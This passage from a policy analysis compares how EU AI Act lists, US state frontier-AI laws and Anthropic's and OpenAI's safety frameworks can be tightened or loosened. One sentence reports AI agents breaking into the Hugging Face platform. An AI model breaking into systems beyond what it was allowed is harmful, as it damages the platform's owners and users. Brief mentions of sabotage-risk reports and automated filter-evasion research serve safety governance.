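| Excuse a model above the compute threshold | Provider | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it poses no systemic risk | The stricter duties apply |
| Designate a model as a systemic risk | Commission | Criteria in Annex XIII | The model avoids the stricter duties |
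| Reopen a designation | Provider | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" | The designation stays |

### The list of high-risk uses

Article 7 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the tests for changing the list in Annex III. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within one of the list's eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. To remove one, it must find that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. In both cases it judges risk by the same eleven criteria, including how many people a system could harm, whether they can opt out, and how much good the system does.

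Suppose officials could score risk from 0 to 100. The uses on the list score between 40 and 90, and anything above 10 counts as significant. Officials can't add a new use that scores 25, because it is less risky than every use on the list. They also can't remove a listed use whose score falls from 40 to 25, because 25 is still significant. Any use that scores between 10 and 40 therefore keeps its current status.

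This gap protects the existing list against change in both directions, much like the gap that switching costs can justify. The test is a conditional ratchet because the condition about overall protection applies only to removal. The strictness of that condition depends on how "overall" is read. Removing any duty takes away a little protection, so a very strict reading would block every removal. But Article 7 refers to protection "under Union law", not under the AI Act alone, so the Commission could argue that other law, such as data protection law, covers whatever risk remains.

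The words "no longer" may also make it hard to remove a harmless use that legislators listed by mistake. Such a use never posed a significant risk, so it can't have stopped posing one. A court might well read the phrase more generously, but it better fits a use whose risk has fallen.

The Commission's power to tighten the rules is also limited, because it cannot add a ninth area. If a dangerous use appeared outside the existing eight, the Commission could only propose a new law. Under *Article 112*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, it must report by August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the Act needs new areas. It must also assess every year whether the list of uses and the list of banned practices need changing. It sends these yearly findings to Parliament and the Council, but Article 112 does not require it to publish them.

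The Commission bears the burden of proof whether it wants to add a use to the list or remove one. A company that believes its product is harmless or a charity that believes an unlisted use is dangerous can send the Commission evidence, but Article 7 gives no one a right to a decision. The US Clean Air Act, by contrast, lets anyone petition for a change to the list of toxic air pollutants and gives the EPA 18 months to answer.

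Parliament or the Council can block a change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The procedure is the same whether a change tightens or loosens the rules, so it slows both equally.

### Exemptions from the list

A system whose use is on the list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four kinds of exempt system: those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

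The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. The provider has to produce evidence, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone before it starts selling. The July 2026 amendment kept the registration duty but dropped the short summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry. Outsiders can still see which exemption a provider claims, but they have less information to check the claim against.

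The standard of proof is nominally the same for adding an exemption as for deleting one, since the Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" for both. The asymmetry comes from two other rules. First, the Commission "is empowered" to add an exemption but "shall" delete one if the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Second, no amendment may reduce the overall level of protection that the Act provides. Because this baseline is the protection provided by the AI Act itself, the Commission would find it harder to rely on other laws than under Article 7.

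Suppose a program copies details from CVs into a standard form before a recruiter reads them. Its provider might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks. Researchers then show that such programs often leave out foreign qualifications. If the evidence is concrete and reliable, and only deleting the exemption would maintain protection, the Commission has to delete it. Preparatory programs that harm nobody would then lose the exemption too. Article 6 provides for modifying an exemption only where there is evidence of harmless systems, so it isn't clear that the Commission could narrow the exemption to exclude only the harmful ones.

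The identical standard of proof also has a drawback for safety. A worrying but inconclusive study would not be enough to delete an exemption, even though the provider holds most of the evidence about its own system.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the Act if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities once its provider has used more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. This threshold puts the burden of proof on the provider. Without it, the Commission would have to show that each model has these capabilities.

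Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider cannot demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the argument. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. That seems to leave little room for a provider to argue that safeguards contain the risks of an otherwise dangerous model.

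The timing makes this harder, because developers plan large training runs in advance and the two weeks can begin before the model is finished. The provider would then have to argue from smaller models and forecasts.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission itself must then justify the designation using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's autonomy and its use of tools.

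After the Commission designates a model, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, and the Commission may decline to reassess. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

For example, if the Commission designates a model on March 1, the provider can first ask for a reassessment on September 1. If it does, and the Commission takes three months to confirm the designation, the provider can't ask again until June 1 of the following year, by which time it may well have replaced the model. The requirement for new reasons resembles the new-information exception for US discharge permits. Both are meant to stop companies from arguing the same case repeatedly. But the EU requirement gives no clear remedy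 to a provider that could have won the first time with better arguments.

Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. It has no equivalent clause for models that cross the compute threshold and whose providers fail to rebut the presumption.

### Moving the compute threshold

The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art". Unlike the tests for high-risk uses and exemptions, this one doesn't require the Commission to maintain protection, so it could raise the threshold as easily as lower it.

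Moving the compute threshold shifts the burden of proof for a whole group of models at once. Suppose 40 models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, 30 of them with less than 10²⁶. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer apply to those 30, even though nobody had shown that any of them was safe. The Commission could still designate them, but it would have to make a separate case for each.

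France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that prioritized reviewing the threshold that year but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, which the Commission would need if it had to designate more models individually.

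Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The official text of July 27, 2026 still set it at 10²⁵.

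The Commission does not appear to have used its other powers to change the list or the exemptions either. It may not be able to yet, because the July 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 7. The earliest start date for that article is December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the clause that delegates these powers to the Commission took effect on August 1, 2024. Either way, adding a use to the list has no practical effect until the high-risk duties apply.

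The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any models or accepted a rebuttal. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, gained enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026. The office sent its first formal requests to providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

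### The July 2026 amendment

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act by ordinary legislation, so Parliament and the Council did not have to satisfy any of the tests above. It postponed the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

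The regulation also loosened some duties permanently. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. The regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Several of the regulation's recitals, its opening explanatory paragraphs, claim that it does not reduce protection. Recital 2 refers to the level of protection that the Act's provisions "seek to achieve". This baseline is the Act's eventual goal, which a delay can leave unchanged while people go without the protection in the meantime. Recital 40 justifies the delay by citing missing standards, late national authorities and higher costs, and does not claim that protection stays the same.

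The regulation also gave the Commission a new power to limit high-risk duties where matching duties in product law give equivalent or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. For example, if medical-device law made manufacturers manage risks as thoroughly as the AI Act does, the Commission could release a maker of diagnostic software from the AI Act's risk-management duty. The maker would still have to check its data for bias under the AI Act if medical-device law did not require that check.

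This is a conditional ratchet, and the Commission has to show equivalence. But the regulation requires the Commission to adopt these limits by August 2, 2027, and sets no deadline for adding a dangerous use to the list. Officials with little time will therefore work on the limits first.

Parliament and the Council removed machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent ones into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. This arrangement has the same aim as the one for medical devices, but delay has a different effect. The AI Act's duties still apply to AI in medical devices if the Commission is late in deciding that medical-device law is equivalent, whereas AI in machinery may have no equivalent duties at all if the new machinery rules are late.

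### A new ban

The same regulation tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from December 2, 2026, less than five months after the regulation's adoption.

A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for making such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material. Providers can still sell general image generators, but they need safeguards such as filters and ways to deal with reported misuse.

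The Commission could not have added this ban alone, because it has no power to amend the list of prohibited practices. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps and the harm to women and children. Legislators did not have to meet a standard of proof, and they acted quickly against a harm that was already visible. Their quick action is weaker evidence of how they would handle a hazard that experts still dispute.

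### Whether the delay is a regression

Digital rights groups regard the postponement as a regression in itself. For another 16 months, employers can use software to rank job applicants without the safeguards that the Act promised. The final level of protection is unchanged, but that doesn't help an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects in the meantime. Belgium's Constitutional Court accepted similar reasoning when it annulled the two-year delay to the Brussels low-emission zone.

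In that case, however, the court held that the stricter stage had already come into force, because the Brussels parliament's first attempt to postpone it, in October 2024, had failed. The EU's postponement took effect just before the delayed duties were due to begin. It took little away from what the law required on July 26, 2026, but it is plainly a weakening if the baseline is the timetable that legislators published in 2024. The US court in *Abraham* chose publication as the baseline for appliance standards, but its reasoning depended on the wording of the appliance statute, and the AI Act has no comparable clause to bind Parliament and the Council.

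Part of the loss will also continue after the delay ends. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. According to recital 39, a provider that has sold one unit by the start date can keep selling the same model afterward. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell it to new private customers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from launch.

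Software changes often, so many systems will lose this exemption. But the exemption gives providers a reason to avoid significant redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer. The bans have no such exemption, so they also cover systems already in use.

The Commission argues for delay on the grounds that companies could not reasonably comply yet. The Act states many requirements in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to translate them into tests that engineers can run. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without them, it must guess what a regulator will accept and may have to redo the work later. National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact point for supervision, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing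 cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

These are good reasons to doubt that the duties would have worked well in August 2026. But public bodies caused some of the delay. The Commission missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and the version it later published, described in Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, was still a draft. If late preparation is enough to postpone a duty, those who dislike the duty have little reason to prepare on time.

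The argument about standards also supports a narrower delay than the one Parliament and the Council adopted. Their regulation postponed both technical requirements, such as accuracy and cybersecurity, and the duty of some users, mainly public bodies, to assess how a system will affect people's rights before they use it. The argument is strongest for the technical requirements and weaker for the assessment duty, which depends less on engineering standards.

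The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the same final dates at the latest. That would have tied the delay to the reason for it and might have ended it early. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but won't be brought forward if the standards are ready sooner. Under the recitals, the Commission is to have everything ready in time to avoid further delays. If it isn't ready, Parliament and the Council can postpone the duties again.

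## How US state AI laws and developers' safety frameworks can be changed

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, whereas the tests in the EU AI Act bind a public body. Under the state laws, a developer can tighten or loosen its rules on its own authority, as long as it publishes an explanation.

### Changing a framework under state law

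The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks and secures its models, but the company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards.

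If the developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, whether the change strengthens or weakens the framework. It doesn't need approval or any particular amount of evidence, and it can weaken a safeguard on March 1 and publish the justification on March 31.

The rule slightly resembles *State Farm*, since it requires reasons for both tightening and loosening. But judges can strike down an agency's decision if the reasons ignore an important aspect of the problem, and SB 53 sets no comparable standard for a company's justification. "Our competitors have stopped running this test" would probably satisfy the law. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also leaves "material modification" undefined. A company that starts testing its models every six months instead of every three could decide that the change is immaterial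 and say nothing.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same rule. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes New York's 30-day duty, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's.

Developers can't change the legal definitions that determine which of them the law covers. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

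Legislators do not have to meet an evidentiary standard to change a law either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state amended it before anyone had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendment also redefined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, so a start-up with $300 million in revenue is exempt from the additional duties of large developers, however dangerous its models are. The main reason for these changes was to make the act consistent with California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law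 Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment also replaced New York's "safety and security protocol" with a framework like California's.

Colorado loosened a 2024 act that required companies to take reasonable care that high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, did not discriminate. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date from February 2026 to the end of June 2026, and it later rewrote the act. Both changes needed only ordinary legislation, and nobody had to show that the systems had become less likely to discriminate.

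### When Anthropic could not rule out a danger

Anthropic has had a voluntary framework since 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. From October 2024, the policy also required "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough below the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic couldn't make that case, it had to apply stronger safeguards.

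When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters against dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models.

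Suppose the threshold is doubling a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. In a trial, the model multiplies that chance by 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 2.8. This result is inconclusive, like that of the 60-to-50 solvent study. A company that needs proof of danger would therefore do nothing, while one that needs proof of safety would add the safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that OpenAI too has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. The framework presents this as caution in particular cases and does not commit the company to doing it every time.

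A "cannot rule out" trigger becomes harder to avoid as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Applying the extra safeguard when in doubt is sensible if the safeguard is a report, but would be much harder if it were a halt to training.

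The affirmative case also doesn't stop a company from changing the safeguards. Eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking its filters than through theft by an employee. This argument was about the hazard and may be right, but Anthropic both made and accepted it just before it had to meet the standard.

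### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, dropped that general commitment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

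The argument is serious, but it is about competitors, not about whether the models are less dangerous. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company that is far ahead loses less by keeping it. The rewrite removed the promise in most of the cases where the company would have lost a lot by keeping it.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development if necessary in two cases. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. If the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, neither commitment applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider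 pausing in other cases too.

The new policy does contain some ratchets. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons "equally or more robust" over time. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't achieve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals the company has met or meaningfully changed. One was to develop an automated method of finding ways around its filters, which it completed in October 2026, almost three months early.

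The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

But the board can amend the policy, including any of these ratchets, after consulting the Trust. The procedure is the same for tightening and loosening, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed.

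Anthropic has also made smaller changes to its framework since the start of 2025, some making it stricter and others loosening it. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before it built models that needed the current one, because it no longer thought that dangerous capabilities came in neat levels. In April 2026, it let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising to show completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

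### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

The rewrite also shifted the burden of proof for automated research. Anthropic used to need an affirmative case that a model was below the threshold. Now it considers the threshold met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely.

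In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second test so that it does not count cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 units a year to 5 without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but the test is not met. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process, and a steady trend could just continue. That is a reasonable definition of a runaway process, but it means that AI could be doing half the work of a leading laboratory without triggering the measures.

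METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the question with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

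A plausible crossing would have been a strong reason to apply the safeguards under the old approach, but under the new one Anthropic could still decide that the threshold had not been met. On November 10, the company announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A forecast lets the company prepare before measurements show that the threshold has been met, but it is harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

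Meeting the threshold triggers plans for ambitious security research, for recording all critical AI development inside Anthropic, and for outside reviews of risk reports. The company must delay development only if the commitments about competitors apply, though it may also choose to delay.

### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. "Critical" means that a model could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, so it must halt further development of any such model until it does.

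The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements because of what a competitor does. If another developer has built or released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" it, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area on these conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
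- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Under the last condition, OpenAI can't lower its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but it can come close. Suppose OpenAI's full safeguards would block 95 percent of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 40 percent. OpenAI could go down to 50 percent and still be more protective. The other conditions would then have to prevent the harm, and OpenAI judges for itself whether the added risk is meaningful. If four other companies used the same clause and each added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each might call its own contribution small, but together they would add two percentage points.

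A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if anyone can already use a dangerous model from another company, but still inconvenience its honest users. However, the clause has no provision for restoring the safeguards if that company improves its own or withdraws its model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both make some commitments depend on their rivals, but they treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards if it suspects a reckless release by a rival but can't confirm it, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay does not apply if the company suspects that it is far ahead but has no clear evidence.

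| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger measures | Crossing a capability threshold | A finding of High or Critical capability, from tests and overall judgment |
| What permits weaker ones | A board amendment. Weapons protections must stay as robust under the present text | An amendment, or a rival's release on the conditions above |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
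| What the company publishes | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions, and a change log | Test results and reasons for major releases, with possible redactions |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect models approaching them. Its February 2025 version described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic adopted a similar position a year later.

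### What OpenAI dropped in 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead deal with persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research, partly because it could not study them properly without classified information.

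In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the reasoning on persuasion unconvincing. OpenAI's earlier framework had defined a critical level of persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see why a model with that ability could not cause severe harm. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

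Fortune also noted that OpenAI, which had said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, would now consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. The older limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change was partly in how risk was labeled.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new structure more sensible and the treatment of models used inside the company much better, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so did not commit OpenAI to much. If the phrase "sufficiently minimize" has no number or standard of proof attached, OpenAI can accept weaker evidence for a safeguard without amending the framework.

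### What the state laws can enforce

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. For the smallest companies the large-developer duties cover, those with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that only the state attorneys general can enforce the framework duties, and that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. An AI safety group can't sue a developer for breaking its framework the way an environmental group can sue a factory for breaking its discharge permit. California does let certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

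According to the law firm Akerman, neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes rules on the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest, and the publication of their reports. The auditors will check whether a company has kept its promises, so a company that promises less will pass more easily.

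This gives developers a reason to promise less, just as the factory had a reason to hide how far it could cut its emissions. They also have a reason to keep ambitious commitments out of the documents the law covers. Anthropic says it handles requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 is its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI weakened one of those extra practices, it might not have to justify the change under SB 53.

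Having separate documents can also help safety. OpenAI's legal framework, written to satisfy regulators, covers harmful manipulation and so restores part of what the company voluntarily dropped in 2025, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. The legal framework also lacks the rival-release clause. If OpenAI used that clause to lower its safeguards, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under the legal framework, or amend that framework and publish its reasons.

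A company can also tighten its practices without binding itself. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which describes the company's recent measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Unless Anthropic writes the pause into its legal framework, it can probably end the pause without giving any state a reason.

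## Whether ratchets suit evidence about AI hazards

The EPA took nine years to decide on the chemical industry's 1996 request to remove the solvent MEK from the list of air pollutants. The agency revised its estimate of the safe concentration during that time, but every study it had still applied to the product on sale, because the molecule hadn't changed. A regulator who spent nine years on an AI model would finish long after the developer had replaced it.

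### A hazard that changes with each release

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Researchers call its error on text it hasn't seen "pretraining loss". In reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

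Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general scale of capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A regulator who cleared GPT-4o and then saw a similar loss for o3 would have had little warning of the difference.

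The pace of AI progress isn't steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Their loss when predicting the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A legislature that relied on the older trend and scheduled a review every two years would have expected a fall of about 0.044 between reviews. At the new rate, a fall of that size takes less than four months. These figures cover only one company's models and code, so other developers' progress may look different.

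A ratchet on a chemical keeps a restriction on a known substance, but an AI rule usually has to cover a class, such as hiring software or models above a certain size, whose members keep changing. Engineers can therefore change what the rule covers even when a non-regression clause stops officials from weakening its text.

### What a frozen compute threshold covers

California's law applies to models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under a full ratchet, legislators could lower that compute threshold but never raise it.

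*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale. Better algorithms alone raised the scores of leading models by about 0.297 units a year. Within three families of Llama models, scores rose by 0.168 units on average each time training computation was multiplied by e (about 2.7). A year of better algorithms therefore raises scores as much as multiplying training computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

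At that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. A new model with that capability would fall far below California's threshold, even though nobody had loosened the law.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families give different answers:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after two years |
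|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 10²⁶ |
| 4 times (Llama 2) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times (Llama 3.1) | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 50 times (high end of the range) | 4 × 10²² |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure. But even at the Llama 2 rate, the compute needed for the capability would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ within two years.

This already seems to be happening, judging by Anthropic's own figures. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the totals aren't low because a later stage of training was left out.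 According to McCandlish, relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone also meant that the rules didn't cover a serious incident that July, when AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, a tenth of California's. This would roughly restore the original coverage of California's law, because by the sixfold estimate, what took 10²⁶ operations when the state enacted it in September 2025 takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ now.

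David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that compliance costs would favor rich laboratories over small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He predicts that Anthropic's draft federal bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

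His figure for leading models fits poorly with Anthropic's disclosure, but he has a point about the long run. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A start-up that now uses 10²⁴ operations and grows at 4.5 times a year would cross 10²⁵ in about 18 months. A fixed threshold can therefore apply to more companies each year and still miss more of the capability that worried legislators. Under a full ratchet, legislators could lower the threshold to catch that capability but could never raise it to spare small companies. They also couldn't add a revenue test like California's, because that would loosen the rule.

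### Tests that wear out

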